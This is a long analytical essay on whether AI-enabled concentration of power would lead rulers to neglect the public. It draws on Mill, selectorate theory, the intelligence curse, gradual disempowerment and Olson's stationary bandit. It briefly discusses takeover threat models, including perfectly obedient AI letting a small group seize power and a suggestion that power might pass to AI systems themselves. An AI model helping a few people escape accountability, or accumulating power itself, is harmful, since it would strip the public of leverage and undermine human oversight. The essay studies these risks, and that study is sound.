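# Unaccountable power as a catastrophic risk: the argument that concentrated actors need not serve the public

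## What the argument says

The argument from unaccountable power holds that a few people with great power who answer to nobody have weak incentives to look after everyone else, so an extreme concentration of power could be a catastrophe in its own right. The worry is old. James Madison asked in *The Federalist* whether "parchment barriers" could hold back "the encroaching spirit of power". Writers on artificial intelligence have taken it up again because AI may come to do the work of the soldiers, officials and taxpayers whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the first post on a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, ranks concentration of power as the largest and most serious kind of AI risk in the long run.

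The argument applies to a king or a mine owner as much as to the head of an AI company. AI matters to the argument because AI could make powerful people less dependent on others than any king has been.

### The terms

Following the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. The philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes "power to", which is ability, from "power over", which is a relation between people. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do what he would not otherwise do. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar does not treat power over others as bad in itself. He argues that how worrying it is depends on how strongly it affects each person, how much of their life it reaches and how many people live under it.

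Power is concentrated when a very small group can make society's important decisions without needing anyone else's agreement. By that standard, the world is unequal, but power is not yet concentrated. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the wealth of the three richest men at around $1 trillion and counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections. Yet the largest national economy produces only about a quarter of the world's output, and no company has revenue equal to even 1% of it. Even after a coup in the most powerful country, many important decisions would remain outside the plotters' control.

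Accountability means being answerable to others who can impose consequences, such as removal, punishment, or the withdrawal of work, money or custom. Dependence means needing other people's labour, taxes, purchases or armed service to keep power or wealth. The two overlap, since workers can hold an employer to account because the employer needs them, but either can exist without the other. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep people healthy even if nobody threatens it, because sick people earn less. A judge can jail a minister who does not depend on the judge for power or wealth.

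General welfare is how well the whole population fares, not just those in power and their supporters. National wealth is a poor measure of it because a country's output could triple while all the gains went to the rulers and their guards.

People use the word "catastrophe" loosely about concentrated power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes "power centralization" as leading to inequitable distribution of benefits and greater inequality. These are serious injustices, but a society can often undo them. A monopolist who overcharges may lose a court case, and a government that underfunds one region may lose the next election. Stead and Hobbs count concentrated power as an extreme risk only if a small group severely disempowers a majority of people and the new order sustains itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse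 it. An outcome is catastrophic in this sense when the loss is severe, falls on most people, and leaves them unable to correct it for a very long time.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way of regaining it, as an existential outcome even if people survive in material comfort. That judgement depends on a view about what is valuable. As 80,000 Hours points out, someone who values political power only as a protection against tyranny would find nothing missing under a benevolent dictator who could guarantee high welfare forever. The argument from incentives is clearest when it avoids this dispute by defining catastrophe in terms of general welfare, as an outcome in which most people fare very badly, or far worse than they could have, and stay that way.

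### Why the powerful attend to others now

Few presidents or chief executives can do as they please. The table lists the main ways other people can penalize them for neglecting the public.

| Channel | Cost to the powerful | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Loss of office | Heads of state; company heads face shareholders' votes instead |
| Courts | Fines, overturned decisions, prison | Both |
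| Taxes on work | Less revenue when people are ill, idle or unwilling to pay | Heads of state |
| Employees who can quit | Work slows or stops | Both: company staff leave, officials resign or drag their feet |
| Soldiers and police who can refuse | Orders go unenforced | Heads of state |
| Customers | Lost sales | Company heads |
| Rivals | Defeat, replacement or loss of market | Both |
| Threat of revolt | Overthrow | Heads of state; company heads mainly through damage to property or pressure on the government |
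| The inner circle | Removal by coup or by board vote | Both |

The last row comes from Stead and Hobbs, who observe that heads of state have had to rely on generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and that company heads have had to rely on boards and senior executives. This row differs from the others because a ruler who needs only the generals can satisfy them with privileges that never reach the public. Employees, customers and taxpayers are far more numerous, so pleasing them comes closer to serving everyone. Anyone who needs a very large workforce must also persuade many people that the work is good, or at least acceptable. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million.

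*Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes, sorts the checks on power differently. Law and elections are formal checks. Capital, armed force and the ability to earn money are checks on hard power because they are widely distributed. Access to information is a soft check, and the other checks depend on it, since voters and customers cannot punish what they never hear about. The notes stress that losing one check makes the others easier to remove.

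This interdependence matters most for the formal checks. A court order binds a president because police officers will carry it out, and an election removes one because officials and soldiers accept the count. If those people are no longer needed, the law may remain on paper with no one to enforce it. Ball makes the same point about democracy, that people can be losing their power even while they still vote for their representatives.

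### The five premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. How the powerful treat others depends on their motives and their incentives.
2. Much of their incentive to serve the public comes from accountability and dependence.
3. Extreme concentration of power removes both accountability and dependence.
4. Goodwill, profit and concern for reputation do not reliably replace them.
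5. The neglect or abuse that results would be large enough, and last long enough, to be a catastrophe.

Premise 1 is almost a truism, but it omits that a ruler with good motives can still do harm through ignorance. One commenter on the *Sense-making* notes argues that power corrupts mostly by distorting what powerful people know, because their subordinates have strong reasons to bring them flattering reports. If that is right, accountability both disciplines selfish leaders and helps well-meaning ones learn, through elections for example, that a policy has failed.

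Premise 2 does not require cynicism about politicians. Democratic governments have a mission to serve their citizens, and many of the people in them believe in it. 80,000 Hours adds that governments at present have a selfish reason to do so, because happier and healthier people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. The words "much of" in premise 2 matter because a critic who thinks governments serve the public mostly out of sincere belief will expect good government to outlive the selfish reason.

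Half of premise 3 follows from the definitions. If a group needs nobody else's agreement, no outsider can veto its actions or remove it, so it is not accountable. But it may still depend on other people. A despot may make every decision alone and still need peasants to grow food and soldiers to guard it, which gives him some reason to keep them alive and fit. To end this dependence, the group must have another way to produce wealth and apply force, which AI that could replace most human labour would provide. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the resulting loss of incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse".

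Most of the disagreement is about premise 4, and its key word is "reliably". A single generous ruler would not refute it. Whoever gained power would have to be generous, as would their successors, even when other people's interests conflicted with their own. Similarly, profit and reputation would have to keep rewarding service to people who may have little left to sell and no way to punish an actor with a bad reputation.

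Premise 5 makes one claim about how large the harm would be and another about how long it would last. History supports the first. The Khmer Rouge, whom 80,000 Hours cites as an example of unchecked rule by a few, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. But their rule ended, and the second claim depends on lock-in, meaning that the new order becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. Each claim needs its own support. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this for every route to catastrophe, because evidence for one step, such as handing decisions to machines, does not show that the later steps would follow.

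### "Need not", "will not" and "will harm"

Premises 1 to 3 imply only that people who hold extreme power *need not* serve the public, because nobody could penalise them for failing to. The claim that they *will not* serve it is a further prediction about their conduct, and the claim that they *will harm* it predicts something worse. For example, the owner of the only shop within fifty miles need not stock fresh bread, but may do so anyway out of pride or fondness for the neighbours. The owner would neglect them by no longer bothering, and would harm them by giving them less than they paid for.

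Only premise 4 takes the argument from the claim that powerful actors need not serve the public to the claim that they will not. Someone can accept that extreme concentration would free the powerful from every outside pressure and still expect goodwill, profit or reputation to make them behave well.

However, the argument does not require that most unaccountable rulers would neglect the public, because its conclusion is about a risk. Even if four in five such rulers were kind, to take an illustrative figure, a one-in-five chance of lasting neglect for billions of people would still be a catastrophic risk. A critic therefore has to show that the substitutes for accountability are dependable, and examples of rulers who behaved well are not enough to show this.

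The argument needs further assumptions to show that concentrated actors will harm the public. 80,000 Hours offers two. The people most willing to seize power may be malevolent or extremely selfish from the start. People who began with good intentions would be tempted to abandon them whenever others' interests became inconvenient, and would face no repercussions if they did.

The distinction between neglect and harm matters less when the public owns little. People with land, tools and savings can survive a good deal of neglect by their rulers, as villagers under distant emperors often did. If wages have collapsed and most people live on payments from whoever controls the machines, neglect leaves them hungry and so differs very little from harm.

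### Why obedient AI would not solve the problem

Much work on AI safety concerns alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend. The argument from unaccountable power applies even if that task succeeds. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, and argues that unaccountable power is still a problem because the operators may be very few and everyone else may have lost their leverage over them.

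AI's obedience could even make matters worse. Seizing or abusing power has always taken many people, including, as the LessWrong post notes, soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could slow things down. Perfectly obedient machines would never resist, so the better the AI served its owner, the fewer people the owner would need to persuade. Stead and Hobbs extend the point to the inner circle, arguing that a leader with loyal AI systems could also do without the generals or the board. Unreliable AI might hold ambitious people back because, as 80,000 Hours notes, someone planning to take power has less reason to use a system that might turn on them.

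The argument depends on whom the AI obeys. A system that put the law ahead of its owner, and refused unlawful orders as a conscientious officer might, would restore one of the channels in the table. Perfect obedience to the owner rules out such refusals. The argument does not require malice, unlike most discussion of misuse, the deliberate use of AI to harm others. An owner who simply stopped thinking about the public could bring about the outcome it describes.

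### Where critics disagree

Some critics argue that markets would be enough, because competition and the pursuit of profit would keep passing the gains from AI to ordinary people, however the owners felt about them. Others expect generosity to be enough, since in a world of enormous wealth even slightly altruistic rulers could keep everyone comfortable at almost no cost to themselves. A third group thinks concentration is safer, because a single holder of dangerous technology would have no rival to race or fight and could keep weapons such as engineered diseases from spreading widely. Still others think any small group will continue to need everyone else, either because AI will not replace enough human work or because voters and institutions will adapt quickly enough to preserve that dependence.

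## The case that unaccountable power neglects the public

In *Government*, an 1820 article for the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the Scottish philosopher James Mill presented what he thought was a proof that unchecked rulers would ruin the people under them. Few people now share his certainty, but later versions of the argument are also based on what a ruler stands to gain or lose by the way he treats his subjects.

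### Mill's deduction

Mill argues that people need government because most of what they want takes labour to produce, there is never enough of it, and a stronger man will take it from a weaker one if he can. People therefore give a few men the power to protect everyone else. But those men have the same desires as everyone else, and now nobody is strong enough to stop them. He concludes that every reason for setting up a government is also a reason for restraining it. Anyone who expects a king to restrain himself has to explain why ordinary people would not do the same, since if they did, nobody would need a king.

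Mill took seriously the objection that a king, or a few hundred nobles, can consume only so much and, once satisfied, might protect what was left for everyone else. If so, the public would be better off with fewer rulers. Mill credited this view to Thomas Hobbes and the French Economists, and admitted history did not settle the matter. Rome had suffered under Nero and Caligula, but the Danes had made their king absolute to escape their nobles, and Mill thought them as well governed as any people in Europe.

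Mill's answer depends on what rulers want power for. People get what they want mainly through the actions of others, so Mill defined power as security that others will act as one wishes. A ruler can obtain obedience by reward or by pain. Rewards use up goods, so a ruler who wants more obedience always wants more goods. Mill thought pain works better than reward, but only if the ruler punishes every lapse. He concluded that unchecked rule leaves the public with bare subsistence and in terror. For evidence he pointed to the West Indies, where English gentlemen, whom he considered favourable specimens of humanity, had treated their slaves with appalling cruelty.

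Mill himself nearly identified the weak point in this argument. He granted that there would be a limit to what rulers took if ruling people were like herding sheep, with no resistance to fear and nothing to gain from severity. In his argument, rulers use terror only because they need obedience. A ruler whose machines did all the work would need very little obedience, so Mill's reasoning gives him hardly any motive for terror. But it also gives him no motive to keep anyone fed. Unlike a shepherd, who wants the wool, this ruler might want nothing from his subjects except the land they live on.

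Mill's psychology is crude, and the historian Thomas Macaulay soon objected that rulers also care about being well thought of. *James Mill on the Conditions of Good Government* (2017) also warns against reading the essay as Mill's whole theory of government. Mill's account of checks holds up better. He argued that a body meant to check rulers must share the community's interests and be strong enough to defeat everyone with an interest in misrule, even if they all combine. He hoped an elected House of Commons with short terms could do this, because a member would suffer more from bad government after returning to ordinary life than he could gain from it in office.

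### What gives the checks their strength

Madison had the same doubt about "parchment barriers". Dean Ball borrowed the phrase for the title *These Parchment Barriers* when he reposted the September 2026 essay that launched AI Futures, the OpenAI team's blog. He connects the phrase to David Hume's remark that political leaders have "nothing to support them but [popular] opinion".

Ball argues that Hume was right for a practical reason. A state's monopoly on force has always consisted of soldiers, police officers and a huge bureaucracy, who all had to be willing to turn up. They were paid from taxes on the wages or production of other people, who also had to be willing to pay. Ball describes the modern state as the result of long bargaining among the owners of capital, the holders of political power and the people. The people had a place in the bargaining because nobody could run a state without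 them.

Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, and data centres could produce the revenue. The people might then have little or no say. Ball, who writes for himself and not for OpenAI, wants to set one holder of power against another, as the American founders did. He does not conclude that power should be spread as thinly as possible. He thinks a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm millions would also strike the wrong balance.

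Hume's remark doesn't specify how many people's support a ruler needs. The number matters because a few generals are cheaper to satisfy than half the adult population. Mill saw part of this when he wrote that if a small group of men choose the representatives, they will choose ones who promote the group's interests. Four American political scientists later turned this observation into a theory.

### Selectorate theory

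In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues try to explain good and bad policy by how leaders keep their jobs. They assume that leaders want to stay in power and, as long as their position is safe, to control as much revenue as they can. Leaders don't have to be cruel or unusually greedy for people who seek high office.

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) describes every society as nested groups. The largest contains all the residents (N). Some residents belong to the selectorate (S), the people who have a real say in choosing the leader. Within the selectorate is the winning coalition (W), the people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a junta, W might be a dozen officers. A speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* points out that the scheme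 also fits companies, since shareholders vote on who runs them.

The theory then proceeds in four steps.

1. The leader raises revenue and can spend it on public goods, which reach everyone, or on private goods, which reach only the coalition.
2. A challenger tries to win over some of the leader's supporters with a better offer.
3. The leader survives by giving supporters at least as much as they expect to get by defecting.
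4. The leader keeps whatever is left and can spend it on anything.

A small example shows why the size of the coalition matters. Suppose a leader has a budget of 100. The leader can spend it on a programme, such as clean water, that is worth 2 to each of 1,000 residents, or split it among the W supporters in the coalition. Each supporter gets 2 from the programme or 100/W from the split, so supporters prefer the programme only if W exceeds 50.

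| Supporters the leader needs (W) | Each supporter's share of the split | Worth of the programme to each supporter | What the leader funds | Total benefit to residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2 | 2 | The programme | 2,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | Either one | 2,000 or 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | The split | 100 |

If the leader depends on ten supporters, each of them gets 10, the other 990 residents get nothing, and the total benefit falls from 2,000 to 100. Nobody in the example wishes the 990 any harm, but the leader would lose office by funding the water, because a challenger could offer each of the ten supporters five times what the water is worth to them.

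By the same arithmetic, the programme benefits society on balance once it is worth more than 0.1 to each resident, because the total then exceeds the 100 it costs. A leader with ten supporters will not fund it until it is worth more than 10 to each resident, or 10,000 in all. Such a leader therefore will not fund programmes worth between 0.1 and 10 to each resident, even though they would benefit society.

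The ratio of W to S also matters, because supporters who defect to a challenger cannot be sure of a place in the challenger's eventual coalition. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, their chance of a place is W/S. If a leader needs 10 people out of a selectorate of 500, a defector has a 2% chance of lasting favour under the next leader, compared with 50% if the leader needs 250. Supporters facing the 2% chance will stay loyal for much smaller rewards, so the leader can keep more of the revenue.

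So far the budget has been fixed, but healthy and educated people produce more and pay more tax. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith include this in the leader's budget constraint, which in slightly altered notation is

R + N·t·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

On the right is spending: public goods g at price p, and private goods z for each of W supporters. On the left is income. A tax at rate t falls on what the N residents produce, f(g), which rises as they get more public goods. R is income that does not depend on residents' willingness to work, such as oil rents or foreign aid. The package that supporters like best satisfies

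v′(g) / u′(z) = (p − N·t·f′(g)) / W

where v and u measure how much a supporter values public and private goods. The left side is what a little more of the public good is worth to a supporter, measured in private goods. The right side is what it costs that supporter. The cost falls when more supporters share it, and it also falls when the public good brings in more tax.

Suppose a clinic costs 100 and brings in 60 in extra tax by keeping workers healthy, for a net cost of 40. If a leader has ten supporters who share that cost, each gives up 4, compared with 0.08 each if there are 500. If the patients no longer do any taxable work, the net cost rises to 100 and each of the ten gives up 10. Even a leader with no supporters to please would build a clinic that brought in more than 100.

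The public therefore has two separate protections in the model: the number of people the leader must satisfy and the tax revenue from those people's work. AI that replaced workers would reduce that revenue, while AI that replaced soldiers and officials could reduce the number of people the leader must satisfy.

Selectorate theory explains what leaders have to do for other people, so it is less informative about a ruler who needs nobody. Such a ruler spends nothing on supporters and keeps all the revenue, which under step 4 he can spend on palaces or on hospitals. The theory does not predict which he will choose.

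### How well the theory has stood up

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tested the theory on data from many countries and reported strong results. They estimated, for example, that living in a country with the largest type of coalition rather than the smallest added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in "Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival", found a serious statistical mistake in *The Logic of Political Survival*. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, and the two measures have a correlation of about 0.8. Showing that coalition size matters in its own right therefore requires separating its effect from the effects of everything else about democracy. The book tried to do this by replacing its measure of democracy with the part that coalition size could not account for, which gave coalition size the credit for everything the two had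 in common. Clarke and Stone proved that the resulting estimate has exactly the same bias as if democracy had been left out of the analysis.

They then redid the tests with democracy properly included. Of 70 coefficients on coalition size, 28 lost statistical significance and 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The error had inflated 64 of the 70. The life expectancy estimate had been more than four times too large, and the corrected gain was less than three and a half years. The result for government spending reversed, with larger coalitions now associated with lower spending.

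Clarke and Stone acknowledge that the theory may be right and the data flawed, since the measure of W took only five values and the measure of S only three. When they tried a better measure, though, they got 10 significant results against the theory, 2 in its favour, and 17 that were not significant. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the statistical criticism but offered new tests that control for other elements of democracy, and maintained that coalition size does predict public and private goods.

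Gallagher and Hanson's *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015) raises a different problem for the theory, whose most striking claims are about dictators. Many dictatorships have no formal rules about who chooses the leader, or have rules that make no difference. It is then unclear who belongs to the winning coalition, and researchers can hardly measure its size.

Even so, a fixed sum gives each person more when it is split among ten people than among five hundred, and a leader who must please only ten has a reason to pay them rather than build water pipes. But it is unclear how much of the difference between real governments this explains. Clarke and Stone attribute the effects to democracy, which includes much more than the number of supporters a leader needs. Elections, courts and a free press are also forms of accountability, so their finding is compatible with the general argument. But it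 is equally compatible with the view that democratic governments serve the public largely out of sincere belief.

### The threat of revolt

A ruler can still have reason to fear people outside the winning coalition. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this fear to explain why Western elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them.

In their model, the rich give the poor the vote because a promise to share wealth would not be credible. Suppose the poor can organise a revolt in only one year out of ten. In that year the rich would promise to share their wealth, but the poor know that the rich will have no reason to keep sharing it once the danger passes. One year of shared wealth is too little to make up for giving up the chance to revolt. The vote is a better offer because the poor can also use it in the other nine years. As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith summarise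 the 2006 version of the model, the rich democratise in order to commit themselves to redistribution. By the same reasoning, an elite that no uprising could threaten would never have had to offer the vote.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think this model is too simple. Its rulers cannot buy off some of the poor and leave the rest with nothing, though real rulers often do. It also treats the threat of revolution as given, rather than as the result of revolutionaries' strategic choices. In their own model, the ruler's response to unrest depends on where the government's revenue comes from. Free speech, free assembly and a free press make people more productive, but they also make it easier to organise a revolt. A ruler facing unrest can therefore restrict these freedoms or provide more public goods to try to calm people. Restricting freedoms reduces tax revenue, which matters less to a government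 with plenty of other income. In their tests, governments under revolutionary pressure tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian if they had oil rents or foreign aid, and to provide more public goods and democratise if they did not.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine give two reasons why powerful actors (states, companies and other large organisations) care about ordinary people. The first is that people offer a return on investment, usually in taxes or profits. The second is that people affect whether the actor keeps its power, by voting or by posing a credible threat to the regime.

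People can get good treatment because they have something a state or company wants. A state that educates its citizens can later tax their higher earnings. Technology companies give staff free meals and do their laundry. The laundry service probably doesn't raise revenue much, but it may stop a valuable engineer from leaving for a competitor.

Drago and Laine think AI that could do most human work would be more like oil than like the plough or the steam engine, which made workers more productive. Economists usually treat AI as the second kind of technology. Developing such AI would take immense capital, a few companies and states would control it, and its owners could earn money without needing many people. States that depend on oil revenue often neglect their citizens for this reason, and Drago and Laine expect the effect of AI to be stronger. Oil still needs people to extract it, guard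 it and run the ministries, whereas AI and robots could do all those jobs. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy.

Drago and Laine agree with the common reply that people will always want human beings for some jobs, but they think it overlooks who would pay them. Parents would probably prefer a human teacher, for example. But if children will never earn taxable wages, the state loses its financial reason to fund schools, and parents with no income cannot pay the fees.

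They suggest tracking how much government revenue comes from AI companies and their main users to see whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. As AI takes over work, the share from AI companies and their main users should rise towards the share that oil provides in Norway, about 30%, or in Saudi Arabia, 75%. They do not believe that incentives alone decide the outcome, however. Norway is their main example of a country that avoided the curse, which they attribute to its having been a well-run democracy before it found oil.

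Proponents of this argument doubt that the threat of revolt would make an unaccountable regime serve the public. A regime that makes concessions to calm an angry population can withdraw them later. Advanced AI would also help it spot nearly every threat early, and cheap autonomous drones might defeat any uprising it failed to spot.

The two reasons closely match the two protections in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, the taxes people pay and the support or revolt a leader has to consider. Drago and Laine add the claim that one technology could remove both at once. They give much less support for their assertion that powerful actors do not care about people out of the goodness of their hearts. If some do, losing both reasons would reduce what people receive but might not eliminate it. In a later essay in *The Intelligence Curse*, they accept that cultures and institutions have a lot of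 inertia but maintain that incentives shape societies in the long run.

### Institutions that needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems have also needed human labour and thought to function, so they have had to keep people alive, reasonably capable and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society that didn't need human labour and thought.

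Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to workers. Most production is therefore for ordinary people, who can pay because they work. If AI did the work, wages would stop reaching most households, and firms would have less reason to make what those households want. Some of the damage could come early, because people will not spend years training for a job they expect AI to take over, and firms will not pay to train them. This makes it more likely that AI will take the job.

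Like Ball, Kulveit and colleagues begin with the state's need for taxes and soldiers. They add that a government cannot do too much harm to the groups from which it recruits its security forces, and that the people who draft, interpret and apply laws use their discretion. South Korea and Taiwan were autocracies that had to invest in education to develop, and Kulveit and colleagues count this among the reasons the two countries became democracies about two generations later.

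They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, with lower crime and better public services, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy on paper, for example because AI operations outbid them for land and energy. Only absolute disempowerment is plainly a disaster for general welfare.

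The obvious remedy for wages lost to AI is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would reverse the old relation between taxpayers and governments, since citizens would now depend on the government for money. A household living on wages has some means of resisting a bad government, but one living on a state payment has to worry that the government will stop it. The payment would solve the immediate problem of poverty but leave people relying entirely on the government's willingness to keep paying.

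Nobody has seen a society that does not need its people, so forecasts of how one would treat them are also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they all share. If AI stalled at a level where it still needed many human workers, people would keep much of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

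### Rulers who are already secure

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, claims in the 80,000 Hours profile on extreme power concentration that even well-meaning rulers would have no incentive to keep promoting most people's interests once their power was secure. She treats power grabs, economic forces and interference with people's understanding of events as separate routes to such power, so she does not assume that rulers gain it by force. She worries most about combinations of these routes.

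In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how this could happen in the United States without a coup. Elections continue, but the parties rely on AI systems from large technology companies to help pick their candidates, and the systems favour candidates who approve of what those companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best handouts, and they are content because they are getting richer. A handful of people decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else believes.

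Hadshar argues that this has not already happened because human labour is valuable and very hard to confiscate. A government can lock people up, but it cannot take their ability to work and give it to somebody else, so almost everyone has something to bargain with. She says that if AI never improved beyond today's systems, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

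She also offers some evidence about how people treat those they do not need. Rich countries let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them comparatively little. The comparison is imperfect because rich countries do give some aid, and their voters may feel stronger obligations to fellow citizens than to strangers abroad. But it does show that people do not always help when they could do so cheaply.

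### Where the argument needs a villain

Mill's rulers want to dominate other people, Hadshar's may be malevolent or well-meaning at first, and the leaders in selectorate theory mainly want to keep their jobs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, no one has to seek power. Each firm, agency and household adopts AI because it works better or costs less, and the public loses its leverage as a side effect. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies the gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents.

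Competition can lead powerful actors to neglect the public even without the bad motives that older versions of the argument assume. A company that keeps its human staff after its rivals have automated may go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues expect that actors who yield to such pressures will eventually replace those who resist. Similarly, Drago and Laine argue that a state that taxes its AI companies to pay for a universal income could fall behind a state that lets its companies reinvest the money.

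Drago and Laine support this with older examples from *Anarchy as Architect*, a paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could dominate the battlefield and hold power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread out, and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine read this history as showing that states cannot freely choose how to treat their people, because they have to adopt arrangements that can survive against other states. In the industrial age, they argue, the most competitive arrangements happened to include educated workers and a good deal of freedom, but no law of nature guarantees that this will continue.

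The dangers of selfish rulers and of competition call for different replies. An unselfish ruler would solve the first problem for as long as he stayed in power and stayed unselfish, but unselfishness does not remove the pressure of competition. A chief executive may sincerely want to keep 10,000 people employed, but if doing so bankrupts the company, they lose their jobs anyway and a less scrupulous company gets the customers.

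However, competition cannot explain neglect by a ruler with no competitors, who could spend as much as they liked on the public without falling behind anyone. The pressure Drago and Laine describe is strongest while many states and companies are struggling for position, and it ends if one of them wins. After that, the argument that the winner would neglect the public has to rest on the winner's character or on habits formed during the struggle.

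Competition among many AI-run firms and states could also leave the public without leverage, even if no small group made the important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues go further and suggest that a great deal of power might pass to the AI systems themselves. Neither outcome concentrates power among a few people, so their warning could be right even if no tyrant appeared.

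## The case that self-interest and markets still serve the public

Mill expected an unchecked ruler to leave his subjects with bare subsistence. But even a selfish ruler might take less if he thinks ahead, because people who keep part of what they produce go on producing. On this view, selfish people with power often benefit others because doing so makes them rich. Economists make much the same claim about companies, whose heads the public does not elect.

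### Bandits who stay

The best-known version of the argument as applied to rulers comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) recalls a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best kind of government because the king owns the country and, like a homeowner, fixes the wiring when it fails. The remark conflicted with Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not deny that an owner wants his property to be productive.

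Olson found an explanation in 1920s China, when warlords controlled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Warlords taxed their subjects heavily, yet most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson reasons that a roving bandit takes everything he can carry, so his victims stop producing things for him to steal. A stationary bandit who keeps other thieves out can take from the same people every year. He collects more in the long run by taking only a share, because his subjects then have a reason to plant, build and save. He also has a reason to protect them from murder, because he loses tax revenue when they die.

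Olson calls a ruler's stake in society's total output an "encompassing interest". If taxes bring a ruler one third of any rise in national income, he gets one third of the benefit of every road he builds. He keeps spending until the last dollar raises national income by three dollars and his own receipts by one. Society would gain if he spent more, but even this much spending can greatly benefit people who would otherwise live among raiders.

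The same selfishness leads the ruler to raise the tax rate until any further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. Olson therefore compared such a ruler to a rancher, who waters and protects his cattle and means to get as much out of them as possible, rather than to a wolf among elk.

### When the people produce less

Olson presented the theory in words. He and Martin McGuire published the formal proofs in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). A small example with invented numbers shows how the logic works. Suppose national output is 20 times the square root of G, where G is what the ruler spends on public goods such as roads, courts and schools. He takes half of output in tax and pays for G out of that half, so he keeps

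10√G − G

An extra unit of spending brings him 5/√G in tax, which is more than the unit costs him only while G is below 25. He therefore spends 25, output is 100, and the people keep 50.

If people's productivity falls tenfold, output is only 2√G. The ruler keeps √G − G, and an extra unit of spending brings him 1/(2√G), so his best choice of G is 0.25. The table compares his choices with the spending that would maximize society's total output after paying for G, assuming he still takes half in tax.

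| | Spending (G) | Output | Ruler keeps | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 20√G, ruler's choice | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Output 20√G, best for society | 100 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Output 2√G, ruler's choice | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Output 2√G, best for society | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

People are a tenth as productive as before, but the ruler spends a hundredth as much on them, and their income falls to a hundredth of what it was. If he had continued to spend 25, they would have kept 5, but he would have collected only 5 and lost 20. The exact size of the cut depends on the square root, but under any formula with diminishing returns to spending, the ruler spends less when people are less productive.

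An encompassing interest therefore protects people only while their work matters to the ruler's income. Machines could replace people's lost output without restoring that protection. A ruler who lives on taxes from data centres has an encompassing interest in them, and will pay for the power lines, ports and guards they need. Some of this spending would help people, but only by accident, as when a flood wall around a data centre also keeps the next town dry.

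According to Olson, hunting and gathering tribes had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. Being useless to would-be masters spared these tribes from subjugation, but they could also feed themselves from the land, which few people could do today.

Olson thought a selfish majority would govern better than a selfish autocrat, because its members earn income in the market as well as controlling the taxes. In the first version of the example, a majority that takes half of output in tax and earns three fifths of the other half would get 80% of any increase in output. It would spend 64 on public goods, while the autocrat would spend 25. If its members lost their market income, their share would fall to the 50% they collect in tax and they would spend 25, like the autocrat, though they could still vote to spend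 the rest of the tax on themselves.

The theory works less well for a ruler who expects to fall soon, even if his subjects are productive. He gains most by seizing any property worth more than the tax it would yield in his remaining time. Olson thought uncertainty about succession would keep most autocracies from performing well for more than a generation. This is awkward for the argument from unaccountable power, because it implies that the threat of a coup can make a ruler worse, and that a ruler nobody can remove has more reason to look after the country.

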